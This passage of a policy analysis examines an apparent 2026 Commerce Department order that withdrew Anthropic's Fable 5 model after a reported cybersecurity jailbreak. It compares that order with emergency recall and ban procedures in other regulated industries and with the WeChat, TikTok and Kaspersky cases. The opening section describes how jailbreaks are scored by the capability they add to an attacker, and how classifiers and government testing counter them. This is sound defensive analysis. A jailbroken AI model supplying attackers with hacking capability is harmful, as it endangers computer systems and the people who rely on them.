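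After the relaunch, Anthropic published a draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks that applies this idea. It is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Evaluators score how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily an attacker can find it. If the jailbreak adds nothing, evaluators stop scoring and label the finding "informational". Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level from 0 to 4, which evaluators can raise but not lower. CNAS proposes a similar assessment that also considers whether a jailbreak works only for single answers or also for long tasks. This would capture the progress AISI made over two days.

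Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding would score zero. Officials feared that the next jailbreak would expose more of what Mythos could do. CAISI could have tested this by trying to extend the reported technique to harder tasks that other models fail. If it did, nobody has published the result.

Measuring added ability also means that the threshold moves as other tools improve. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have been dangerous, but a model that finds it today scores zero because every scanner detects it.

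A restricted model can become acceptable without being changed, once a competitor releases an equally capable one. Lifting the restriction is then reasonable, since it no longer keeps the capability from anyone, but this lets the least careful developer set the standard for the others. The companies drafting the scale also have a commercial interest in where its thresholds fall.

For Fable 5, the public evidence on June 30 was strongest on whether the reported technique still worked and weakest on what other techniques might expose:

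| Question for a lifting decision | Public evidence on June 30 | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Does the reported technique still work? | Anthropic's new classifier blocks it in over 99% of cases | Results from CAISI or Amazon |
| Do variations of it work? | CAISI tested the new safeguards, according to Anthropic | What CAISI tried and how often it succeeded |
| What would an attacker gain? | Other models matched Fable 5 on the flaws in the Amazon report | Tests on harder tasks |
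| What happens when someone finds another jailbreak? | Anthropic promised to investigate quickly and notify the government | Deadlines, and the point at which Commerce would act again |

### Who has to prove it

The same evidence can lead to opposite decisions depending on who has the burden of proof. Suppose that after testing, there is still a 20% chance that someone will soon find a jailbreak that exposes abilities no other model offers. If the government must show that such a discovery is more likely than not, it has to lift the restriction. If the company must show that the chance is below 5%, the restriction stays.

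The June order put the burden of proof on Anthropic, since the military-intelligence rule behind it presumes that BIS will deny a license. Officials also reportedly insisted at first on guardrails that nobody could bypass. No developer could prove that its guardrails met that standard, so a restriction that depended on it would never end. If the government had instead had to prove that Fable 5 gave attackers something new, Anthropic's comparison with other models might have ended the order within days, unless officials had classified evidence to rebut it.

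A sensible approach would divide the burden of proof according to who has the information. Anthropic had the model, the records of its use and the proposed fix, so it was in the best position to show that the fix worked. The government knew more about which hostile groups might exploit any remaining weaknesses. In practice, Anthropic offered evidence that it had fixed the known technique and made promises about the rest.

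### Who could make the decision

The official who imposed a restriction can lift it fastest, but may have reasons to keep it too long. If an attack had followed the relaunch, people would have blamed Lutnick, whereas the harm from waiting another week was spread across Anthropic and its users. Lifting an order early can also look like admitting a mistake.

Other pressures can make an official lift a restriction too soon. The administration wanted American AI companies to stay ahead, and a Commerce spokesman praised what it had done "in just two weeks". The issuing official can also use the restriction to bargain for things unrelated to the original danger. Anthropic's commitment on future models, for example, did not affect whether the Amazon technique still worked on Fable 5.

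A technical body such as CAISI is better able to judge the tests, but it is not fully independent. It belongs to Lutnick's department, and it relies on voluntary testing agreements, like those with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI described in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, so it may not want to antagonize the developers. The National Security Agency (NSA) knows more about foreign hackers but works largely in secret.

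The June 2 executive order divided model testing among the NSA and other security agencies instead of giving CAISI the central role, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. CNAS wants CAISI and the NSA to reproduce and grade jailbreaks together, without making the final decision. This limit is sound because testers can estimate a risk, but how much risk the public should accept is a political question.

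An independent panel would have no earlier decision to defend. The senators asked in August whether outside experts could take part in the government's benchmarking. It is hard to find people who understand jailbreaks and have no ties to the companies. Amazon, for example, found the flaw in Fable 5 but is also a major investor in Anthropic. Panel members would need security clearances to see classified evidence, so the government would have to appoint them before an emergency. They would also answer to nobody for the result, so they could be careless about either kind of mistake.

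Judges are more independent still, and they can make officials give reasons. But a court reviewing an export order would probably not examine the evidence about a jailbreak, and judges tend to defer on national security, so they are more likely to leave a restriction in place too long. They can also cancel an order for a legal defect while the danger continues. A court would be more useful if Congress or the department had already set a threshold for it to apply.

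A sunset ends a restriction on a set date unless the government renews it. Lutnick set no such date. The restriction may expire while the danger remains, or officials may renew it routinely without looking at new evidence. The length also matters. BIS's temporary denial orders last up to 180 days, and a limit that long would not have affected Lutnick's order, which ended after 18. A two-week limit would have required him to justify keeping Fable 5 offline on June 26, when he eased the restrictions on Mythos 5 and left Fable 5 out of his letter.

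## How do safety regulators stop and restore other products?

US safety regulators can take an airliner, a weedkiller or a heart valve out of use within a day, often without hearing from the manufacturer first, so Lutnick's speed on June 12 was not unusual. But Anthropic had none of the protections that companies often have in these cases. Many of these regulators must state the facts behind an emergency order, several must offer a hearing within days, and a company can usually go to court without meeting the strict ultra vires test.

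### Aircraft and pilots

Under 49 U.S.C. § 46105, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ban a whole type of aircraft from flying. The section, titled *Regulations and orders*, lets the head of the FAA issue an order immediately, "with or without notice", if he or she believes an emergency requires it. The head of the FAA must begin a proceeding about the emergency at once, but Congress set no deadline for finishing it.

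The FAA can also suspend or revoke a certificate, the official approval that an aircraft design, an airline or a pilot needs. 49 U.S.C. § 44709 gives the holder more protection in these cases. Even in an emergency, the FAA must tell the holder its reasons. The holder then has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate agency, to review whether there is an emergency. The Board must answer within five days, and if it finds no emergency, the order has no effect while the holder appeals. The Board must decide the appeal within 60 days and does not have to accept the FAA's version of the facts. According to the NTSB's *How to file Emergency Appeals*, a pilot has 10 days to file that appeal and must surrender the certificate in the meantime.

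Congress added the five-day review in 2000, after a long dispute between the FAA and the air show pilot Bob Hoover. AVweb's *The “Hoover Dam”* reports that 24 people asked for it in the first six months and none won a stay. The sample is small and old, and some of those pilots may have been dangerous. But with only five days to learn the case, a reviewer from another agency may defer to the regulator.

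### Pesticides, medical devices and food

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) normally has to offer a hearing before it suspends a pesticide. The Ninth Circuit noted in *Love v. Thomas*, 858 F.2d 1347, that canceling a pesticide's registration, the approval to sell it, can take one or two years. Congress therefore lets EPA suspend the registration in the meantime to prevent an "imminent hazard". Under the U.S. Code's *Administrative review; suspension* (7 U.S.C. § 136d), the manufacturer has five days to request a hearing, which must begin within five days of the request. A manufacturer that doesn't request a hearing in time also can't challenge the suspension in court.

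In an emergency, EPA may suspend first and hold the same hearing afterwards. The order lapses after 90 days unless EPA has begun proceedings to cancel the registration. The manufacturer can also go straight to a federal district court, which decides whether EPA acted arbitrarily or failed to follow the required procedure.

A customer can bring that lawsuit too, but only if the manufacturer agrees. Under such a rule, Legion would have needed consent from Anthropic, which was in daily talks with the government and might well have refused. According to a Justice Department brief, customers also cannot delay an ordinary suspension by requesting a hearing.

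EPA issued an emergency order suspending the weedkiller dinoseb in 1986, mainly because it could cause birth defects, and growers in the Pacific Northwest sued. The Ninth Circuit invalidated the order in 1988 because EPA had not adequately considered what the growers would lose, according to ELR's *Love v. Thomas* (1988). Commerce has no comparable duty to consider what a model's users would lose when it sends an is-informed letter under the military-intelligence rule.

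For medical devices, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) acts in two stages. If it finds a "reasonable probability" that a device would cause serious harm or death, the U.S. Code's *Notification and other remedies* (21 U.S.C. § 360h) requires it to order companies to stop distributing the device and to tell hospitals and doctors to stop using it. The manufacturer can have an informal hearing within 10 days of the order on whether FDA should withdraw it or expand it into a recall. If FDA finds the grounds for the order inadequate, it must withdraw the order.

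FDA's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Medical Device Recall Authority*, specify much that Lutnick's letter left open. They define "reasonable probability" as more likely than not. FDA must let the company consult with it before issuing the order, and must state its grounds in the order. A company that has corrected the device can ask FDA to end the order, and FDA must answer within 30 working days. But the rules extend the statute's 10 days to 10 working days, and FDA can refuse a hearing if it sees no real dispute about the facts.

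Under 21 U.S.C. § 350l, FDA must first give a food company the chance to stop distributing and recall the food voluntarily, and may issue an order only if the company does not. A hearing must follow within two days of the order. No one below the FDA Commissioner may order a recall or cancel one. FDA must also describe the risk publicly.

The U.S. Code also requires FDA to report to Congress each year how many companies received such an invitation, how many did not comply and how many recall orders it issued. No comparable duty exists for the White House's request to OpenAI. FDA did not order a company to recall food until April 2018, more than seven years after Congress gave it the power. That company sold kratom, a herbal product, and had refused to withdraw it despite concerns about salmonella. Other companies had complied when FDA invited them to, so a formal request can be enough when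 the recipient knows the agency can issue an order.

### Nuclear plants and consumer products

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can make an order effective immediately, but must say why. Under 10 C.F.R. § 2.202, *Orders*, the plant's operator has 20 days to demand a hearing. The operator can ask sooner for a presiding officer to set aside the immediate effect, and the NRC's staff must reply within five days. The order stays in force in the meantime. If the presiding officer rules for the operator, the commissioners must agree before the ruling takes effect.

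The NRC also divides the burden of proof. The operator must first offer evidence that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error". The staff must then persuade the presiding officer that adequate evidence supports both the order and its urgency. Under this rule, Anthropic could have met the first requirement in June with its tests on other models, and Commerce would have had to respond with more than a general reference to diversion.

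To stop a product that poses an imminent and unreasonable risk of death or serious injury, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) has to go to federal court, where it can ask a judge for a recall or other relief (15 U.S.C. § 2061). Since 2008, once the CPSC has notified the manufacturer and filed the lawsuit, it may also, without a hearing, order the company to stop distributing the product before the judge rules. It must rescind that order if the judge finds no imminent hazard (15 U.S.C. § 2064, *Substantial product hazards*).

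The government can act the same day, but it must also start the court case that will test its evidence, so the company does not have to sue to get a hearing. This arrangement would suit AI unusually well. For some less urgent hazards, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) can get a preliminary injunction that lasts at most 30 days unless the judge extends it. A judge decides whether the restriction continues, rather than the official who wanted it.

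| Power | Trigger | Who orders | Notice | Days to a hearing | Who hears it | How the order ends | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation emergency order, 49 U.S.C. § 46105 | Air safety emergency | FAA | None required | No fixed number; proceeding must begin at once | FAA | FAA rescinds or replaces it | Court of appeals |
| Emergency action on a certificate, 49 U.S.C. § 44709 | Safety requires immediate action | FAA | Reasons, but no prior right to answer | 5 to a ruling on urgency; 60 to a decision on the appeal | NTSB | NTSB stays or reverses it, or FAA withdraws it | Court of appeals |
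| Emergency pesticide suspension, 7 U.S.C. § 136d | Imminent hazard, with no time for a hearing | EPA | None before the order | 5 from the request | EPA presiding officer, then EPA's head | Lapses after 90 days unless EPA moves to cancel the registration; final order after a hearing | District court at once; further review after a hearing |
| Medical device order, 21 U.S.C. § 360h(e) | Reasonable probability of serious harm or death | FDA | Consultation first; grounds in the order | 10 from the order | FDA | FDA withdraws it if grounds are inadequate or the company fixes the device | District court |
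| Food recall, 21 U.S.C. § 350l | Reasonable probability that food is adulterated or mislabeled, and would cause serious harm or death | FDA Commissioner | Chance to recall voluntarily | 2 from the order | FDA | FDA must withdraw or change it if unsupported | District court |
| Immediately effective nuclear order, 10 C.F.R. § 2.202 | Public health, safety or interest, or a willful violation | NRC | Facts and reasons in the order | No fixed number | NRC presiding officer | NRC changes it or sets it aside | Court of appeals |
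| Consumer product order, 15 U.S.C. §§ 2061 and 2064 | Imminent and unreasonable risk of death or serious injury | CPSC, after it sues | Notice to the manufacturer | Set by the court | Federal judge | CPSC must rescind it if the judge finds no imminent hazard | From the start |
| June 12 order | "Unacceptable risk" of diversion to foreign military intelligence; emerging technology | Commerce Secretary | A call about four hours earlier; general reasons | None set | Under Secretary, if he grants a hearing | Secretary withdraws it; no end date | Only for plainly exceeding the statute or violating the Constitution |

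### How soon Anthropic would have had a hearing

If Anthropic had asked for a hearing on the evening of June 12, it would have had one by June 14 under the food rules. A pesticide hearing would have begun by June 17, and the NTSB would have ruled on the emergency by the same date. Under the device statute, the hearing would have come by June 22, or by June 29 if FDA counted working days. Lutnick lifted the order on June 30, after all of these dates.

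A final decision would have taken longer. After a pesticide hearing, the presiding officer has 10 days to recommend an outcome and EPA's head has seven more to decide. Even after a one-day hearing, Anthropic might have waited until July 4 for a decision. FDA has 15 working days to decide after a device hearing, so a hearing on June 22 could have led to a decision as late as July 14. Formal procedures would have given Anthropic the government's reasons much sooner, but might not have restored Fable 5 any faster than the talks did.

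Most of these hearings also take place inside the agency that issued the order. Kessler would have been less independent than most reviewers, but Congress often accepts some lack of independence at this stage. It partly makes up for this by letting a court check the agency's reasoning afterwards, which it does not do for export controls.

### Grounding the Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA had to decide what would make the Boeing 737 MAX safe again after two crashes killed 346 people, one off Indonesia on October 29, 2018, and the other in Ethiopia on March 10, 2019. At first the FAA repeated that the plane was safe, while dozens of other countries grounded it, as Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019) reported. Data from the wreckage and satellites then suggested that the two flights had behaved similarly.

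On March 13, the FAA issued its *Emergency Order of Prohibition* (2019), which barred American airlines from flying the two Boeing 737 MAX models then in use and barred those models from American airspace. The FAA acted because two crashes might have shared a cause, before investigators had proved that they did. Boeing had recommended the grounding, so the order led to no legal dispute over notice.

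Investigators traced both crashes to software that could push the plane's nose down when a single sensor gave a false reading. In August 2020 the FAA proposed a list of required repairs and asked for public comments. On November 18 it rescinded the grounding and issued an airworthiness directive, a binding list of repairs. Airlines had to install new flight control software, move some wiring, test the sensors and test-fly each plane. Pilots also needed new training, and the FAA had published a separate report on what it should cover.

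The FAA's *Rescission of Emergency Order of Prohibition* (2020) let a 737 MAX fly "only upon satisfaction of applicable requirements", so each airline could return its planes to service by completing a published list. For MAX aircraft that Boeing had built during the grounding, the FAA kept the final inspection and approval for itself, according to its *737 MAX Timeline* (2020). American Airlines carried the first US passengers after the grounding on December 29.

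FlightGlobal (2020) reported that other countries' regulators carried out their own reviews. The European Union did not clear the plane until January 2021. These separate reviews gave the FAA's decision an outside check. The UK's AI Security Institute had tested Fable 5 and could have provided a similar check. But Lutnick did not need British agreement to restore the model, and the institute could not have kept it off the British market.

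The MAX process was more open than Lutnick's decision to lift the June order, but the FAA refused to release much of Boeing's technical material. In 2023 the D.C. Circuit ruled against a passengers' group that wanted it. The MAX order lasted 616 days, and a software product withdrawn for that long would be obsolete before it returned.

Regulators can publish conditions faster than that. On January 6, 2024, a day after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines plane, the FAA grounded 171 Boeing 737-9 MAX aircraft. It approved detailed inspection and repair instructions on January 24, and planes that passed could return to service. Those instructions took 18 days, as long as the June order lasted.

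### Suspending the weedkiller DCPA

In 2024, EPA issued its first emergency suspension in nearly 40 years, for DCPA, a weedkiller that farmers used on crops such as broccoli and onions, according to Mondaq's *EPA's First Emergency Suspension In Nearly 40 Years Targets Pesticides Containing DCPA*. EPA had asked the manufacturer, AMVAC, for safety data in 2013, including a thyroid study that it did not receive until 2022. EPA concluded from the data that exposure during pregnancy could disturb a fetus's thyroid hormones, which can lower a child's birth weight and IQ.

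EPA publicly warned farmworkers on April 1, 2024, and suspended every DCPA product on August 6. Later that month AMVAC said it would give up its remaining registrations, and EPA finalized the cancellation in October. If EPA had taken no step toward cancellation by November 4, the emergency order would have expired.

The law does not define an emergency, but Mondaq explains that people generally understand it to mean harm that would occur during a suspension hearing. On that reading, the four months EPA took to turn a warning into an order do not justify exposing more pregnant workers during a hearing. AMVAC could still have argued that a few more weeks would add little to the risk after so long. Anthropic could have made a stronger version of that argument if only a handful of people knew about the jailbreak.

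EPA also explained why a milder measure would not work. Labels required workers to stay out of treated fields for 12 hours, but for many crops and tasks the residue stayed at unsafe levels for 25 days or more. EPA had considered changes AMVAC proposed and found them inadequate. Commerce has published nothing comparable on whether, for example, Anthropic could have blocked Fable 5's cybersecurity functions and left the rest running.

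### What changes when the product is an online AI model

Regulators of physical products rarely recover every unit. Farmers may still have a suspended pesticide in their sheds, and Congress requires producers, sellers and commercial applicators to report how much they hold and where. FDA makes device companies check that hospitals received their warnings. Anthropic, by contrast, cut off every user within hours and could restore access almost as quickly.

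FDA's two-stage procedure would protect an AI developer less than it protects a device manufacturer. An order to stop distributing a device leaves existing devices in place until after the hearing, although FDA tells doctors not to use them. When a developer stops serving a model, its customers have no copy to keep using. To protect a developer as much, the first stage would have to be narrower, perhaps blocking only certain requests or customers. FDA can similarly limit a food order to particular regions or markets if that does not endanger the public.

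An early hearing also matters more when access can be restored so quickly. An airline needs weeks of maintenance and training after regulators clear a plane, but a developer that wins its hearing can restore its customers' access the next day. None of this applies to models whose weights people have downloaded, because those copies, like pesticide already sold, are in users' hands.

The rules about harm from withdrawing a product carry over well to AI. The FDA cannot recall a device from hospitals if removing it would endanger patients more than leaving it in use. A similar rule for AI would require officials to consider whether withdrawing a model would leave computer systems less safe, as Moussouris argued the June order did.

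The way aviation regulators approve repairs fits AI less well. An airworthiness directive lists changes to a known design, which Boeing cannot alter unannounced a week later, whereas AI developers may change a model or its filters weekly. The version that alarmed officials may no longer exist by the time of a hearing, and a test passed in June may be weak evidence about the version on sale in July. Conditions for restoring a model should therefore specify a result and require new tests after major changes. The FAA took a similar approach when it accepted alternatives to the required MAX design that achieved "at least an equivalent level of safety" (*737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order*, 2020).

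The largest difference is that Commerce feared people would misuse Fable 5, whereas the MAX crashed on ordinary flights and DCPA was dangerous even when farmers followed the label. EPA's normal test for canceling a pesticide is whether it causes unreasonable harm when used "in accordance with widespread and commonly recognized practice". Fable 5 would probably pass a similar test, since few customers were trying to attack anyone.

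Some device rules also consider whether the user caused the risk. FDA may order a manufacturer to repair a device or refund its price only if there are reasonable grounds to believe that the risk did not come from careless use or maintenance by others. FDA can stop distribution without meeting this condition, so it can act on the danger first and consider fault later. That order suits AI as well, because a jailbreak can require an urgent response even when the developer did nothing wrong.

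Misuse also makes it harder to tell how much a ban achieves. EPA ended new exposure to DCPA when it suspended the product, but an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could try another model. Product safety law offers little guidance on this, because regulators do not usually have to consider whether someone will deliberately replace one hazard with another.

Publishing the evidence is also riskier for AI systems than for aircraft, because a detailed account of a jailbreak helps attackers, while one of a faulty sensor helps pilots. The NRC faced this problem after the September 11 attacks. On February 25, 2002, it ordered nuclear plants to strengthen their defenses, effective immediately. It published the orders but sent the specific security measures to the plants' operators in a confidential attachment, and the reactors kept running. Commerce could likewise have published its legal basis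 and general findings and given Anthropic the technical evidence in confidence.

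## What process did targets of national security technology bans get?

Foreign-owned technology companies that the US government banned on security grounds generally got more warning than Anthropic did in June 2026. WeChat's users had 45 days, TikTok had 270 days under the 2024 statute, and China Telecom had about a year and a half. These bans resemble the June order more closely than restrictions on aircraft or pesticides do, because officials feared what a foreign government might do with the product, as they did with Fable 5.

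### WeChat and TikTok in 2020

On August 6, 2020, President Trump ordered bans on dealings with the Chinese owners of WeChat, a messaging app, and TikTok, a video app. He relied on IEEPA, the sanctions statute, which lets a President block transactions involving foreign property after declaring a national emergency over a foreign threat. The Commerce Secretary had 45 days to specify which transactions would be illegal.

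The Commerce Secretary published his lists of banned transactions on September 18, 2020. The WeChat bans were to start two days later. App stores had to drop TikTok by the end of September 27, and other companies had to stop hosting it or carrying its traffic by November 12. Users faced no penalties, but both apps would have become useless in the United States.

Trump's WeChat order required no advance notice of the list of banned transactions, on the grounds that people can move money instantly. That is a good reason to freeze a bank account without warning, but a poor one for shutting down a messaging app.

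American users of WeChat sued on August 21, but its owner, Tencent, did not join them. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California blocked the ban on September 19, the day before it was to start, in *U.S. WeChat Users Alliance v. Trump* (2020). She found serious questions under the First Amendment, because many Chinese speakers in the United States had no real substitute for the app. The government had plenty of evidence about China in general, but she called its evidence about WeChat "modest". It also had obvious milder options, such as keeping the app off government devices. She rejected the users' claim that the ban was too vague and was not persuaded that the ban exceeded the authority granted by IEEPA.

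TikTok sued on September 18, 2020. Judge Carl Nichols of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia heard the case on September 27 and blocked the app store ban that day, hours before it was due to begin. He blocked the remaining bans on December 7 (*TikTok Inc. v. Trump*, 2020).

Nichols relied on statutes, not the Constitution. IEEPA bars even indirect restrictions on informational materials and on personal communications that transfer nothing of value. The government argued that it was regulating only business deals. Nichols answered that both aims stated in the government's own documents concerned protected material: keeping users' data, including their text and videos, away from China, and keeping Chinese propaganda out of the United States.

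Nichols also found that the Secretary had ignored an obvious alternative. Other officials were already negotiating a sale of TikTok's US business, yet the ban would have started on November 12 even if the sale had gone through. He could consider this because Congress has exempted actions under ECRA, but not those under IEEPA, from APA review.

In a separate Pennsylvania case, *Marland v. Trump*, three TikTok creators lost their request for a temporary restraining order on September 26 but won an injunction on October 30, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *TikTok Creators Win Injunction Halting Trump Administration TikTok Ban* (2021). The government appealed the WeChat and TikTok injunctions, but President Biden withdrew both orders in June 2021, before any appeals court had decided whether the injunctions were correct.

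The two TikTok judges used different tests for indirect regulation. The judge in *Marland* looked at the ban's effect, which would have been to stop more than 100 million Americans from exchanging videos. Nichols looked at the government's purpose. He suggested that officials might lawfully close a newspaper for smuggling drugs, but not to stop it from publishing news. Under the *Marland* test, the June order probably restricted informational materials, if a chatbot's answers count as such. Under Nichols's test, Lutnick could reply that he was targeting hacking tools, not text.

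Another part of Nichols's ruling is more helpful to AI developers. He declined to rely on the Treasury regulation that limits the protection to existing materials, partly because the regulation did not account for indirect restrictions. But he was considering videos made by people, and his ruling does not bind other judges.

### Congress bans TikTok

In April 2024 Congress passed a law banning TikTok after 270 days unless its Chinese parent, ByteDance, gave up control. The President could extend that deadline once, by up to 90 days, if he certified to Congress that a sale was making progress. Congress named TikTok in the law, so no agency had to give the company notice or a hearing first. For other apps, the President must first give public notice and submit a report.

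ByteDance had already had a long chance to make its case. It negotiated with officials throughout 2021 and 2022 over a security agreement, which they finally judged inadequate.

The D.C. Circuit rejected all of TikTok's constitutional claims, according to the Congressional Research Service's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed to hear the case two days after TikTok asked it to intervene, and ruled against TikTok on January 17, 2025, two days before the ban began. In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the Court assumed that the First Amendment applied but found that the law served an important interest unrelated to speech, keeping China from collecting data on 170 million Americans. The Court deferred to Congress's predictions, so it did not require proof that China had already collected the data.

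The justices relied only on the public record and did not consider classified evidence that TikTok could not see. Justice Gorsuch welcomed this and suggested that Congress or the committee that writes court rules might find a fairer way to handle such evidence.

TikTok went offline for several hours until Trump promised to keep it running (Fortune, 2026). On January 20 he delayed enforcement until April 5, and he then kept extending the delay, according to the White House's *Saving TikTok While Protecting National Security* (2025). These delays went far beyond the single 90-day extension Congress had allowed.

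In September 2025 Trump determined that a proposed joint venture met the statute's conditions, with ByteDance keeping less than 20% (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2025). The deal closed on January 22, 2026, just over a year after the ban took effect (Axios, *TikTok divestiture deal closes*, 2026). Oracle, an American technology company, now stores US users' data, an arrangement TikTok had proposed in 2020. TikTok lost in court but stayed online because the President chose not to enforce the law, and in exchange ByteDance gave up control of TikTok's US business.

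### Kaspersky and the Part 791 procedure

Kaspersky is a Russian maker of antivirus software, which can read almost every file on a computer and constantly receives updates. US officials feared that Russia could use it for spying. In September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security told civilian agencies to find Kaspersky products within 30 days, plan their removal within 60 days and start removing them within 90 days. The company could respond in writing before removal began. The department confirmed its decision in December, and within days Congress enacted its own ban on federal use.

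Kaspersky challenged both measures and lost in the D.C. Circuit in November 2018. The judges held that Congress had not unconstitutionally punished the company without a trial. They also held that a ruling against the department's directive would not help Kaspersky, since the statute would still keep it out of federal systems. As a result, no court decided whether the company had received adequate notice.

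In 2024 the Commerce Department banned Kaspersky from selling to Americans generally. It used a procedure in 15 C.F.R. Part 791, which covers technology from companies with ties to "foreign adversaries" such as Russia and China. The procedure has four main steps:

1. Commerce sends its assessment to other agencies, which have 21 days to comment. It can go ahead whatever they say (Code of Federal Regulations' *First interagency notification* (2024)).
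2. Commerce issues a written initial determination, which contains no classified information (Code of Federal Regulations' *15 C.F.R. § 791.105* (2021)).
3. The company has 30 days to respond, and can propose safeguards.
4. Commerce consults the other agencies again and makes a final determination.

The final determination is due within 180 days of the initial one, but the Secretary can take longer if he says in writing that he needs the time. He can prohibit the transaction, allow it, or allow it with safeguards, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Final Determination*.

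A company has no right to see the information behind the decision, even if it is unclassified (Code of Federal Regulations' *15 CFR 791.107* (2021)). Under the version of the rule in force before December 2024, a company could request a meeting, but Commerce could refuse (Code of Federal Regulations' *15 C.F.R. § 791.107*). The same official makes the initial and final decisions, so the procedure lets a company respond but provides no independent review.

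Kaspersky responded and proposed safeguards, but the Commerce Department found them insufficient. On June 20, 2024, the department announced that Kaspersky had to stop taking new US customers on July 20 and stop sending updates on September 29. Existing customers could legally keep the software and had about 100 days to replace it before the updates ended. Kaspersky left the US market and is not known to have challenged this ban in court.

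### China Telecom's hearing on paper

A company needs authorization from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to carry phone and data traffic in the United States. In spring 2020, the FCC ordered four carriers controlled by the Chinese government to explain why they should keep their authorizations, according to Perkins Coie's *FCC Revokes Chinese Telecom's US Authorizations* (2022). The FCC revoked China Telecom's in October 2021, after two rounds of written submissions and one round of public comments (Edwards, 2023).

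China Telecom asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the FCC's decision during its appeal, but the court refused, Law Street Media reported. The company argued that the FCC should have let it obtain the government's evidence, given it a chance to fix any violations, and held a live hearing before a neutral decision-maker (D.C. Circuit, 2023). In December 2022 the judges held that neither the Constitution nor any statute, regulation or past practice required more than the written hearing, according to Justia's summary of *China Telecom (Americas) Corporation v. FCC* (2023).

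The FCC banned China Telecom because of the security risk and because the company had broken promises it made to the government in 2007. The FCC (2021) also had classified evidence but said it did not need it. The D.C. Circuit upheld the decision without considering that evidence, according to Law Street Media's *D.C. Circuit Ends Chinese Telecom Americas’ Appeal of FCC Ban*.

The other three carriers also lost. Two lost in *Pacific Networks Corp. v. FCC* (Katsas, 2023), where Judge Katsas again rejected a complaint about inadequate process. He later wrote the D.C. Circuit's decision against Anthropic. The third carrier lost in *China Unicom (Americas) Ops. v. FCC* (Collins and Bea, 2024), with Judge Bea dissenting.

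An AI developer therefore probably cannot insist on a live hearing. It can still argue for what China Telecom received before losing its authorization, which was a written statement of the case against it and time to respond.

### How declared emergencies end

The WeChat and TikTok orders of 2020 and Part 791 all rest on one national emergency, which Trump declared in May 2019 over foreign technology. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency ends if the President ends it, if he doesn't renew it before its yearly anniversary, or if Congress passes a joint resolution ending it.

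A President can renew an emergency with only a short notice to Congress and the public. Presidents rarely let one lapse, though President Obama did let the 2009 swine flu emergency lapse. Dozens of emergencies under IEEPA are still in force, including the first, declared in 1979 during the Iranian hostage crisis.

Congress could originally pass a resolution ending an emergency without the President's agreement. The Supreme Court ruled this out in 1983, so the President can now veto such a resolution, and Congress needs a two-thirds majority in each house to override the veto. President Trump vetoed two resolutions to end his border emergency in 2019. Congress is known to have ended only one emergency, over Covid-19. President Biden signed that resolution in April 2023, a month before he had planned to end the emergency himself.

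ECRA doesn't require even this weak check. For most of 1994 to 2018, export controls rested on a declared emergency because the earlier export statute had expired. ECRA made the authority permanent, so Lutnick's June order didn't need to rely on a declared emergency that had to be renewed each year.

### The tariff ruling

Trump relied on his power under IEEPA to "regulate" importation when he imposed tariffs on imports from nearly every country. In February 2026, six justices rejected this very broad reading of the law in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), holding that the power does not include taxing imports.

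The six justices in the majority disagreed about their reasoning. Chief Justice Roberts applied the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to grant extraordinary powers in clear terms rather than vague ones. He saw no exception for emergency statutes, and quoted an earlier justice's warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies." Only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined that part of his opinion, while the other three relied on ordinary statutory interpretation. The Court therefore did not establish a rule that judges must read emergency statutes narrowly.

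A developer could use Roberts's reasoning against the June order. He gave weight to the fact that no President had used IEEPA for tariffs in half a century, and similarly, no export control before June is known to have targeted the mere use of an AI model. But the comparison is limited because taxation is a core power of Congress, the tariffs affected trillions of dollars, and IEEPA expressly allows a President to prohibit exports. A challenger under ECRA would also have to show a clear violation of the statute, and a doctrine for interpreting unclear statutes would help little with that.

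The case also shows that winning in a lower court may not bring immediate relief. Two lower courts ruled against the tariffs in May 2025, but courts put both rulings on hold during the appeals, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), so importers kept paying until the Supreme Court ruled almost nine months later.

### Which targets won

| Target | Power | Notice and time to comply | Where the target could respond | Result |
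|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky, 2017 | Homeland Security directive, then a statute | 90 days before removal began | Homeland Security, in writing | Lost in court in 2018 |
| WeChat, 2020 | IEEPA | 45 days, but only 2 after the list appeared | Court | Users won 29 days after suing |
| TikTok, 2020 | IEEPA | 52 days for app stores, 98 for other services | Court, and separate talks about a sale | Won in 9 days on app stores, 80 on the rest |
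| China Telecom, 2021 | FCC revocation | About 18 months from the first order to the revocation | FCC, in writing | Lost in court in 2022 |
| Kaspersky, 2024 | IEEPA, through Part 791 | Written notice first, then 30 to 101 days to comply | Commerce, in writing | Ban took effect |
| TikTok, 2024 | Statute | 270 days | Court, after years of talks | Lost in court; President delayed enforcement until a sale |
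| Anthropic, June 2026 | ECRA | A call about four hours earlier; no time after the written order | Talks with Commerce | Secretary lifted the order after 18 days |

Ralls and Hesai won in court because officials had failed to give them notice or a hearing, but their victories entitled them only to a fairer procedure. The other targets that won did so on free speech grounds and on the limits in IEEPA, helped by the government's weak evidence or its failure to consider alternatives.

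The government won in court when Congress had imposed the ban itself or when an agency had let the company respond and had built a detailed record. This is a small set of cases, and WeChat and TikTok were unusually sympathetic because people used them to talk to each other. The rulings in their favor were also early decisions that no appeals court confirmed.

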